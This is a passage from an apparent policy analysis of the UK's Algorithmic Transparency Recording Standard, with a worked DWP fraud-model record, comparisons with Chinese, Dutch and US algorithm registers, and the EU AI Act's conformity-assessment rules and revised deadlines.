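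The CDEI acknowledged that people could already request most of this information under freedom of information and data protection law, but said it wanted more effective transparency, not necessarily more of it. Officials who know from the start that they will have to publish can plan for it, and records in a standard format are easier to compare. Publication also tells people about tools they had never heard of and so could not have asked about.

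### What 36 members of the public wanted

The government then asked members of the public what they wanted to know. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes the research. In April and May 2021, 36 people took part in online tasks and video discussions, and 32 completed them all. They considered algorithms in parking, policing and recruitment, then designed their own ways of telling people about them. BritainThinks chose a varied group but warned against generalising from the figures because the group was too small.

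Almost none of the participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the A-level results. They wanted all the information to be available, but expected to read it only if they had a problem. They thought journalists and researchers would examine it on their behalf. Technical details came last among the ten kinds of information in the final ranking.

BritainThinks proposed two tiers. Tier 1 would cover what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to find out more. Tier 2 would contain everything else, for anyone who wanted to look it up.

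The ATRS adopted both tiers but left out an important part of BritainThinks' proposal, which was that organisations should tell the people affected about an algorithm directly, for example in a letter or on a sign, especially when the stakes for them were high. Instead, both tiers go on the same web page. BritainThinks had predicted that putting information online would do little for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it.

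The records can still be useful. In the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, the policy specialist Gavin Freeguard argues that campaigners and others can read them and tell the public what they find. But this helps general scrutiny more than it helps someone who has just received a refusal and doesn't know an algorithm was involved.

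### From pilot to mandate

The Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) introduced the first version of the standard on 29 November 2021. That version's second tier had five parts: who is responsible, what the tool does, how it fits into decisions and who oversees it, what data it uses, and what risks and impact assessments the organisation has recorded.

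Nine teams tried out the standard, and the first records appeared in June 2022. About 100 supplier representatives also took part in discussions, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022). A revised version in October 2022 added fields on how well the model performs and whether its data are complete and representative. These additions were useful because a description of a tool has little value without information on whether the tool works.

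On 6 February 2024 the government announced that the ATRS would become mandatory for all departments. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) followed in March with a searchable repository and offered nine-week cohorts in which several teams would write their records alongside one another. The government did not publish the detailed rules until 17 December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). For those ten months, departments knew that they would have to publish records but not exactly which tools were covered or what they could leave out.

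Version 4 of the template came out in May 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that this version separates the data used to develop a model from the data the model handles in daily use. This helps departments that buy a large language model, because they may know very little about the developer's training data but should know what data they are putting into the model.

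### A policy without a statute

No Act of Parliament requires anyone to publish an ATRS record. The government consulted on a legal duty and reported in 2022 that most respondents were in favour, but decided not to legislate "at this time" because the work was at an early stage. Lord Clement-Jones later tried to add a duty on public bodies to a data protection bill. The Open Data Institute supported him in its *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Lords Committee Stage*. The bill did not become law because Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election.

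Enforcement therefore happens inside government. The permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department, approved the scope of the mandate. Departments seeking approval for some high-risk digital spending also have to explain how they are meeting the mandate. But under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that says it isn't meeting the mandate doesn't automatically lose the money and only has to explain why. No regulator can fine a department for a missing record. A member of the public could ask a court to hold a department to its own published policy, though that is less certain than relying on a duty in an Act.

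People have a statutory right to ask for information under the Freedom of Information Act, and departments can't always refuse because they plan to publish it under the ATRS. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, refused a request about AI tools that it intended to list in the repository, citing an exemption for information that a public body plans to publish later. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) ruled in September that DWP was not entitled to use that exemption.

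### Which bodies have to publish

The mandate applies to all ministerial departments, such as the Home Office, and all non-ministerial ones, such as HM Revenue and Customs. It also applies to arm's-length bodies (public organisations with some independence from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The National Infrastructure Commission is probably exempt because it does neither. Organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies, are exempt. The government started with 17 of the largest departments and then moved on to the rest.

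Local councils, police forces and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland can publish records but don't have to. The CDEI had wanted a duty on the whole public sector. Leaving these bodies out creates a large gap, because councils and police forces make some of the decisions that affect people most, including decisions about social care and arrest. Four of the nine pilot teams that helped to improve the standard came from a council or a police force.

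### The two-part test for tools

An organisation covered by the mandate must publish a record for any tool that meets either of these conditions:

- The tool has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect.
- The tool interacts directly with the general public.

"Significant influence" includes sorting or scoring cases for a human to decide. The test is therefore broader than the data protection rules on automated decisions, which apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. A "public effect" is an impact on members of the public, for instance on their money, legal rights or access to a programme. The policy also covers tools that process what people have submitted, such as applications or complaints.

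DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that meets the first condition, although it does not decide anyone's benefits. The tool predicts which messages from Universal Credit claimants suggest a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those sooner. If it ranks a message too low, the claimant may wait longer for help.

The CV tool would also qualify if a department used it to choose which applicants a recruiter considers. Chatbots on government websites qualify under the second condition, whether or not they influence any decision.

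The duty to publish a record begins when a tool reaches its beta or pilot phase and continues while it is in full use. When a department retires a tool, it should update the record to show this. Departments don't have to publish anything about earlier stages, when the design is easiest to change.

Ofqual is a non-ministerial department, so an exam algorithm like the one used in 2020 would need a record today. But the policy doesn't require a department to publish the record a set time before first using the tool. This matters less for a tool in daily use, because critics can persuade the department to change it later. An exam algorithm runs once, so a record published on results day would come too late for critics to get the algorithm changed before it was used.

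### Hard cases

The same technology can need a record in one setting and not in another. An annex to the scope policy gives examples.

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need a record |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting recognition | Reading paper application forms for a public service | Digitising old documents for an archive |
| Large language model | Summarising the public's responses to a consultation | A civil servant using Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting |
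| Statistical model | Scoring one person's priority for a service | Forecasting total demand for the service |

Software that reads handwritten application forms may misread some styles of handwriting, making those applicants less likely to succeed. A misreading in an archive usually just makes a document harder to find. But if officials later search the archive for proof that someone has lived in Britain for decades, an error could lead to that person losing the right to stay. The archive's software would then arguably need a transparency record, but someone in the department would have to notice that the use had changed.

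It is harder to decide whether ad hoc use of a chatbot needs a record. Summarising a meeting does not need a public record. But if a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into the same chatbot and decides the claim from the summary, the chatbot has processed what a member of the public submitted and has probably influenced a decision about her. On a natural reading of the test, that use needs a record. Departments find tools for the repository by asking teams what they use, so they are unlikely to learn of one caseworker's habit. The department would do better to forbid the practice, or to provide an approved tool and publish a record for that tool.

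Demand forecasts are exempt because they don't involve decisions about individuals. The policy distinguishes "specific operational decisions" about individuals, organisations or groups from analysis that supports broad policy. This distinction works well for a forecast of next year's energy use. It is less clear how to treat a forecast that a department uses to close a particular jobcentre, since the people who rely on that jobcentre are surely a group. I expect many departments would treat the forecast as exempt, and the annex would give them some support.

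### What departments can withhold

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. A department considers how it would respond if someone requested a complete record written for internal use. If it would release the whole document, it should publish the whole record. If it would redact some passages, it should remove those details or make them vaguer. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing, though according to the policy, this is expected to be rare.

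Some exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to transparency records. A department can refuse a freedom of information request that would cost too much to answer, but it can't withhold a record because of cost. Personal data shouldn't prevent publication either, because a record describes a tool and not the people it assesses.

Under the policy, departments should preferably describe a sensitive detail in general terms rather than leave it out. A department that doesn't want to name its data sources could describe the type of data they contain. This is particularly relevant to fraud detection, since a fraudster who knew exactly what raised a claim's score could avoid it.

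Commercial secrecy, under section 43 of the Act, needs the most care because so many government tools involve outside suppliers. The policy warns that applying this exemption too broadly would undermine the purpose of the ATRS. Companies that want to sell such tools to government should accept the openness the public sector expects, and departments should make this clear when they invite bids. This is good advice for new contracts, but a department with an older contract may have less leverage, and the guidance mostly suggests reassuring the supplier that the template requires only general information.

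### One record, field by field

The current template has one sheet for the public and eight for specialists, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021). Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information.

For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from 16 December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment.

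| Part of the record | What DWP disclosed | What DWP withheld or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The team and the job title of the official responsible | Nothing significant |
| Purpose and rationale | Why DWP checks advances, and what it did before | Nothing significant |
| Use and human role | Staff decide on the requests that the model refers | How often DWP uses the model |
| Model | It sorts requests into high risk and not high risk | Its name, version and design |
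| Development data | A link to a fairness assessment | The type, quantity, source and completeness of the data |
| Live data | It comes from Universal Credit claims | How DWP processes, stores and shares it |
| Risks and impact | A conclusion that concerns are "minimal" | Any specific risk |

DWP explains the model's purpose well. It paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of this. It used to require all claimants to attend an appointment in person before it paid an advance. The model lets it concentrate on fewer people, which benefits claimants who need money quickly.

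The human role is also unusually well designed. Staff receive a mix of requests that the model rated as high risk and requests from a control group, without seeing a risk rating or knowing that the model made the referral. This should make them less likely to defer to it than the manager in the ICO's example, who could see that a candidate was rated red. DWP overstates the point when it writes that humans make all payment decisions. Elsewhere the record mentions requests that are "approved automatically", so the safeguard seems to apply to refusals.

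DWP reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. It doesn't give the underlying rates in the record, so readers can't tell how many people the model flags wrongly. If staff found a problem with 2% of randomly chosen requests, they would find one with about 6% of those the model flagged, and 94 of every 100 people flagged would have been flagged wrongly. If the random rate were 20%, that number would fall to 40. The comparison also relies on staff decisions, so any honest claimant they wrongly refused would count as a success for the model.

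DWP reports that the median delay is one day longer for people who are flagged but still get their money than for people whose requests go through automatically. The median doesn't show how long the longest delays were.

DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. It has an understandable reason not to list the features that raise a score, but it is less clear how a fraudster would benefit from knowing whether DWP had checked its training data for gaps, or whether the data consisted of tables or text. The policy's preference for general descriptions seems to apply here.

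The risks section is the weakest part of DWP's record. The template has one field for impact assessments and another for risks and how the department reduces them, and DWP filled both with the same statement that it has minimal concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment. The guidance's fictional example, about a council that allocates school places, lists risks with a remedy for each and links to data protection and equality assessments. DWP describes some safeguards elsewhere in its record but doesn't state which risks they address.

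The link to the fairness assessment is more useful. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which DWP completed in July, reaches the same reassuring conclusion but adds that the department will retrain the model because this could reduce the measured statistical disparities. The December record explains when DWP generally retrains the model but doesn't mention this decision. DWP also withheld the version number, so readers can't tell whether the fairness results apply to the model now in use.

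### What a refused claimant could learn

If DWP refuses a woman's request for an advance, she can learn from this record that a model may have picked out her request, and that the decision should have been made by a member of staff who had not seen a risk score. She can also learn that she may ask for another advance and that the refusal doesn't decide her Universal Credit claim. DWP states that she can appeal in the usual way but doesn't explain how in the record.

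She would not learn whether the model had flagged her. Her request might have been part of the control group, or another fraud check might have caught it. She also would not learn why her request looked suspicious or why the member of staff refused it. She could learn something from the fairness assessment about how the model treats groups of people, but not whether the model had made a mistake about her.

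The record would be most useful to her as a guide to what to ask next. She could make a freedom of information request for the fields that DWP withheld, and complain to the ICO if DWP turned the request down. She could also use data protection law to ask for the information DWP holds about her, including any score, although DWP might argue that releasing it would help fraudsters. All of this depends on her finding the record, and the ATRS does not require DWP to mention it in the refusal.

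## What the published records show and whether they make government accountable

The official repository of ATRS records was nearly empty for its first two years. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that public bodies registered fewer than ten tools in 2022, while the standard was still voluntary. Computer Weekly reported only seven records in March 2024, just after the government announced the mandate. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) put the total at 33 in January 2025. By May there were 59, of which the Government Digital Service had added 53 in the previous 12 months.

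The number of records jumped again around the end of 2025, the government's deadline for publishing records of all the tools that departments had identified by March of that year. Pi and colleagues counted roughly 80 records in 2025, and by April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found 133 in June and July. The latest figure, 136 records from 73 public bodies in August, comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, for which a small research group downloaded every record.

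Even ministers have given different figures for the number of records. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70. In November another DSIT minister, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put the total at "over 36", which was technically correct but probably copied from an old figure.

### Why no count shows how much is missing

These totals don't show how complete the repository is, because nobody knows how many tools should be in it. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to the ATRS. Eleven days later, in an answer with the same title, Murray acknowledged that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". The 136 records would account for at most about two-thirds of the tools that the mandate covers if public bodies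 use 200 such tools, and at most 14% if they use 1,000.

The total also includes tools outside the mandate, because some councils and police forces publish records voluntarily. It counts every tool equally. In January 2026 the repository's search page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, listed two mortgage calculators and a tool for predicting tides alongside software that checks Universal Credit advances for fraud risk. It also listed online tests for sifting job applicants, which are similar in purpose to the CV tool. A public body could therefore raise the total by adding ten calculators while leaving out a fraud model.

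The Government Digital Service overstated its knowledge when it wrote that meeting the December 2025 deadline gave it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people use. A department could meet the target even if it had overlooked a tool or introduced one in April 2025.

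Murray also told Parliament that a team can get money for a tool within the mandate only if it first commits to publishing a record, although the UK government's guidance allows the team to give an explanation instead. Spending controls apply only when a team asks for money, so they could easily miss a tool that a department bought years ago or one that staff built without new funding.

### What Parliament and campaigners found

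In March 2024, the NAO reported that eight of the 32 organisations that answered its survey said they were "always or usually compliant with the standard", according to Computer Weekly. Only seven records existed then, at least one of them from the police, so some of those eight organisations had published nothing. They may have had nothing to publish, though an organisation can't be sure of that without checking. Low compliance was not evidence of rule-breaking, because the standard had been voluntary until February 2024.

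A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, noted that 70% of the bodies in the NAO's survey had been piloting or planning AI tools. It concluded that too few departments were being open about their algorithms and that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It also doubted that DSIT had enough leverage over other departments, and asked DSIT to report within six months on how well they were complying with the ATRS. UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) lists a letter from DSIT's most senior official about the recommendations, dated 18 November 2025, nearly eight months after the committee's report.

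According to Pi and colleagues, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular review of its entries and some form of penalty for incomplete or missing ones. The ATRS has no penalties, and only the officials responsible for a published record have to review it.

Meanwhile the legal charity Public Law Project had built its own register. *The Tracking Automated Government register* describes a database that covered 55 automated tools by October 2023, including tools used by the Home Office, DWP, the Ministry of Defence, police forces and councils. The database explains how each tool works, as far as outsiders know, and flags those that may discriminate. The charity's *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent* reported that the official repository held only seven records, none from the Home Office or DWP.

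Finding these tools took a lot of work. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the charity combined several methods, including asking public bodies for the data they held on particular people. Such a request needs the person's consent and reveals only what is relevant to that person's case. The article argues that clients and their lawyers shouldn't have to dig for this information.

The charity also graded each tool by how open the government had been about it. In August 2024 it rated 38 of the 55 tools low, 16 medium and one high, according to *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*, Stuart’s post on a website for welfare rights advisers.

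This is strong evidence that the official repository was missing important tools in 2023, but weaker evidence about the repository today. The independent register includes tools from police forces and councils, which the mandate doesn't cover, and its total was still 55 in 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. DWP, which had published nothing, now has six records, as many as any other body. To find out what is still missing, someone would have to compare the two lists tool by tool.

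### The British and Chinese registers

Pi and colleagues read the official rules, guidance and templates for the ATRS and for Beian, China's algorithm filing system, and analysed the published entries in both. They compared the two systems' aims, legal basis and coverage, the information each requires, and how each publishes and updates that information. They did not try to judge how well either works.

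A company in China that offers the public a chatbot or a recommendation service has to file it with the regulator before launch. The company completes a security self-assessment, using one of seven templates depending on the kind of algorithm, and a company with a large generative model also goes through testing and consultations with local officials. Companies have ten working days to report any change. Regulators can fine companies that don't file, or shut down their services. By November 2025 the registry contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. The public sees very little of the information filed. The regulator releases lists as Word documents, with basic facts such as the company's name and the algorithm's main purpose.

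In Britain anyone can search the records online and read everything that departments don't withhold. But no outsider verifies what the departments write, so Pi and colleagues call the system "self-declared transparency without review and verification". In China, by contrast, the regulator can demand a great deal of information that the public never sees.

The Chinese system differs from the British one in scope and purpose as well as strictness. It applies to private companies, particularly those whose services could influence public opinion. Companies with large models have to submit lists of blocked keywords, so part of the system's purpose is to control what people can read. Pi and colleagues couldn't observe how thoroughly Chinese officials check what companies send them. Still, the comparison shows that a government can attach deadlines and penalties to a register.

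### A police record that nobody updated

A record published by Hampshire and Thames Valley Police in 2022 shows why deadlines matter. It covered DARAT, a tool not yet in use, which was designed to help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. The record described the tool's data sources and listed 46 risk factors, far more than DWP disclosed about its fraud model. It contained no impact assessment, only a promise to provide one before deployment.

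Pi and colleagues found that as of 2025 the police had not added the assessment or changed the record. The police had put DARAT on hold, but the researchers knew this only from other sources. Someone who relied on the official record would have assumed that the police still planned to use the tool, and might have spent months campaigning against it.

The mandate doesn't bind police forces, so a department, which it does bind, might take more care. But the standard is also weak. It requires organisations to update a record after a "substantive" change, such as training the model on new data, but it lets them decide what counts as substantive and sets no fixed deadline.

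### How the UK compares with 72 countries

Das and Guha's study covers many more registers in less depth. They gathered 8,368 records from national registers and international inventories covering 72 countries, and sorted the contents into 23 kinds of information. The UK has 133 records, far fewer than the Netherlands (1,507) or the United States (3,611), but these registers count different things.

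| Register | Entries | Whose tools | What affects the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 133 | Mainly central government | Tools must influence decisions with public effect or deal directly with the public |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | Public bodies, including municipalities | In one study, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing |
| United States | 3,611 | Federal agencies, which have to keep inventories | NASA alone supplied 14.6%, and 44.6% of entries were still in development |
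| China | 5,822 | Companies offering services to the public | Companies must file before launch |

Many of the American entries would not need a record under the ATRS, which requires one only once a tool reaches the pilot stage. The Dutch total is harder to discount, since the Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population. The most obvious reason for the Dutch total is that municipalities there take part, while few British councils do.

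The UK still does better than most countries, many of which have no register at all. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries it assessed require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

The UK's ATRS template has fields for risks, impact assessments and appeals, as Pi and colleagues' breakdown of it confirms. DWP filled in all three for its fraud model, though in little detail. Das and Guha's most worrying finding, that registers rarely include questions about risks or appeals, is therefore wrong about the UK. By their count, only the Dutch and American registers include questions about risks, and only the American one includes a question about how people can appeal.

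The most likely explanation is that Das and Guha worked from the short searchable summary of each British record, which gives details such as the organisation and the stage of development, and not from the full page. This would also explain why they found the UK's records almost 100% complete, even though DWP had withheld 17 fields from a single record. Their UK results therefore probably describe the repository's index. With the mistake corrected, three of the 16 registers would have fields for risks and two would have fields for appeals, so their general conclusion still holds unless they misread other registers in the same way.

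Das and Guha also checked whether different lists for the same country included the same tools. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory, has 135 entries for the UK, almost the same number as the ATRS. The researchers used names, organisations, web addresses and descriptions to find possible matches between the two, then reviewed them by hand. They could verify only six matches.

The overlap between the two lists can't reliably show how many tools the ATRS has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method would give 133 × 135 / 6, or about 3,000 British government tools, which would mean the ATRS has missed nearly all of them. But the method assumes that both lists are random samples of the same set of tools, and these lists have different rules about what to include. Das and Guha also warn that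 they may have missed matches because of differences in names, dates or how each list groups its tools.

The small overlap between the UK's register and the European inventory probably has more to do with how the lists were made than with unusual secrecy in Britain. The Netherlands' register is 11 times the size of the UK's, yet it contained verified matches for only 5.4% of the inventory's Dutch entries, compared with 4.4% for the British ones. In Norway the figure was 74%, so two lists can agree when they have a similar scope. The six British matches are good evidence that no single list of government AI is complete, but they don't show how many departments have broken the rules.

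### Does publication make departments accountable?

The main argument for publishing records is that it makes departments answer for their tools. It has three premises:

1. The people a tool affects, or others acting for them, find its record.
2. They learn enough from the record to recognise a problem.
3. They can do something about the problem that the department can't ignore.

The premises are much more plausible for journalists and campaigners than for someone whose claim the Department for Work and Pensions refused. This is because a campaign group needs to find and understand a record only once to expose a tool that affects thousands of people.

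In February 2026 Lloyd, a minister in the House of Lords, described the ATRS as the government's "primary mechanism" for informing the public about the use of data in AI systems (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As BritainThinks warned, few people will know to look in the repository. It has a good search function and email alerts, but these help only people who already know it exists.

Professional readers are better placed, since they could read all 136 records in under two working weeks at half an hour per record. Pi and colleagues cite a 2025 report on policing by Amnesty International UK as an example of campaigners using the records to investigate government algorithms. Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025) argued that departments had experimented out of public view for years and that their use of AI was only now starting to become visible. The first premise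 is therefore true of the people who matter most for general scrutiny, though they are few and have other material to read.

There is less evidence for the second premise, and most of it is Dutch. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on European registers, including a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen. She found that oversight bodies and campaigners in the Netherlands considered the published information of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. If watchdogs can't learn much from a register, ordinary citizens are unlikely to learn more. British records may be better because the ATRS template is quite detailed, but that depends on the answers, and DWP's answers on risk contained almost no information.

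The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. It describes the result only as "insights" for future work and does not appear to have published the findings by early December. It says it analysed published records, which could show whether they are clearly written, but finding out whether people understand and trust them would require asking people.

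The third premise is the weakest. No regulator enforces the ATRS, and a refused claimant usually can't tell whether a tool was involved. Claimants can go to court, but the Public Law Project has found that judges have examined few automated decisions and warns that unlawful practices could develop as a result. It has started researching how transparency could better support such cases.

Campaigners and MPs can sometimes get a department to act by embarrassing it. The number of records has quadrupled since the Public Accounts Committee complained that there were only 33. The committee probably deserves some of the credit, although the mandate was already in place. But this is evidence that pressure gets departments to publish records, not that it gets them to fix or withdraw a bad tool. Neither Pi and colleagues nor Das and Guha give an example of a department fixing or withdrawing a tool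 because of something in a record. They weren't looking for examples, so there may be some, but supporters of the ATRS would surely advertise a clear success.

### What records can do without many readers

Supporters can reply that writing a record is useful even if hardly anyone reads it. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made Dutch officials consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues report that case studies of six Dutch public organisations led to similar conclusions.

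This seems plausible for Britain too. An official who has to name the person responsible for a tool may discover that nobody has that responsibility. The effect should be strongest when officials write the record while they can still change the design. A department that writes one years after launch, to meet a deadline, has much less reason to reconsider anything. Many of the records from late 2025 may have been written this way, since they covered tools that departments had identified by March.

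A second reply is that readers can learn things from many records that they couldn't learn from one. Pi and colleagues found that even China's very short entries show which companies dominate the industry and how quickly generative AI has spread. In Britain, the January 2026 search page listed two tools for drafting replies to correspondence and a third for sorting it. The Public Accounts Committee had complained that the government had no systematic way to share what it learned from pilots and risked paying for the same work several times. An official planning another correspondence tool could search the repository and call the teams that already have one. That would help, though more by saving departments money than by making them accountable.

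Critics worry that registers can give a false impression of oversight. Peljto and colleagues cite a study of Amsterdam's and Helsinki's registers, which found that the cities had listed mostly uncontroversial tools and left out sensitive ones, such as those for detecting welfare fraud. The study called this kind of openness "ethics theater". The ATRS is less open to this criticism than it used to be, because it now includes several of DWP's tools. But the government sometimes writes as if publication were a safeguard in itself. Clark told Parliament that over 70 records had been published, "ensuring safeguards" for the tools in them. Publication alone can't ensure this, because someone still has to check that the safeguards described in a record exist.

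The NAO could do some of that checking, since it already audits departments. It could choose 20 records at random each year and compare each with the department's internal documents and the tool in use. If it found no serious errors, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all the records had one. Departments wouldn't know which records the auditors would choose, so they would have a reason to keep all of them accurate.

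## How the European Union verifies AI systems

The ATRS relies on departments to describe their own tools and has no penalty for a poor description. The European Union's AI Act also covers private companies and backs its rules with fines, but it leaves most of the checking to the companies that build the systems. Before selling the CV tool in the EU, its vendor would have to show that the tool meets specified requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment, which the vendor could complete without involving any outsider.

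### The CV tool under the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One is AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, credit scoring, policing and employment. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a minor task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The CV tool profiles applicants when it scores them, so it is high-risk.

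The vendor would then go through these steps:

1. It makes the tool meet the Act's requirements. It has to manage risks, use suitable data and check them for bias, keep logs, give employers proper instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.
2. It sets up a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents.
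3. It writes technical documentation that would let a regulator judge whether the tool complies, and keeps it for ten years.
4. It assesses conformity by "internal control", checking its own procedures, documentation and development process against the Act.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and adds the CE marking.
6. It registers itself and the tool in a public EU database.
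7. It monitors the tool after sale and reports serious incidents, generally within 15 days. A substantial modification means a new assessment, unless the vendor planned and documented the change in advance.

For some systems, a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by an EU country, checks the work. If a company selling a biometric system has fully applied the relevant European standards, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Every other use in Annex III, including employment, goes through internal control. The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, confirms that within Annex III notified bodies currently deal only with biometrics.

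The vendor could therefore complete every step and still sell a tool that selects qualified men far more often than qualified women. The Act requires it to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to reduce them, but sets no limit on the gap. A vendor that calculated only the impact ratio might sign the declaration in good faith. A regulator would later read the documentation only if someone gave it a reason to, but it could then ask why nobody had compared qualified applicants, order changes, and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

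The Omnibus now allows companies, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. Using such data is better than guessing ethnicity from names, as several of the companies the ICO audited did. But one condition bars other parties from seeing the data, which could prevent outside auditors from repeating the companies' tests.

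A rejected job applicant would learn more than she would in Britain. The employer would have to tell her that it had used a high-risk system, and she could find the system's instructions for use in the database. These should cover the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The database won't list the private employers that use the tool. Providers must still register systems they have exempted, but the Omnibus removed the public summary of why each one isn't high-risk.

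### The dates that now apply

None of these duties binds the vendor yet. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and other uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
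| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The National Law Review also gives December 2027 as the date for AI used in employment.

A vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of a tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then change little. It is unclear whether retraining a CV tool on new data would count as a change to its design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

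### What harmonised standards do

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without defining the term. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into instructions engineers can follow. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks that each standard reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it meets the parts of the law the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

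The standards committees are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act, on quality management, in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October. It appears to be the only one with that status so far. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development, but the 18 include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

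CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May. The draft logging standard reached the same stage that month, 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the end of May 2027 as the standard's publication date. The quality management standard took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, vendors would have about three months to apply it before the rules for hiring tools begin.

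To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would be held for the next version, so a vendor could gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that experts had already pointed out.

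An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for compliance with EN 18286, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. That standard also lets an organisation leave out some controls, while the Act sets duties that a vendor can't drop. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the new standard as one developed in Europe for the Act's article on quality management. A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of its paperwork for EN 18286. Both standards govern a company's procedures rather than its product's results, so the only presumption of conformity now available would do little to show that the CV tool is fair.

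### How many notified bodies exist

*Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of designated notified bodies, but no official total appears to be available, and the number may well be zero. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that designation could begin only after further EU and national rules, perhaps in early 2027. It had already warned of a shortage in October 2025, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Its members want an easier route to designation, but the expected timing supports their warning.

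As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's introductory text, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the rules for products begin. If national authorities process the applications slowly, the maker of the tumour-detecting software could have trouble finding anyone qualified to assess it, unlike the CV tool's vendor, which assesses its own product.

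### General-purpose models and the AI Office

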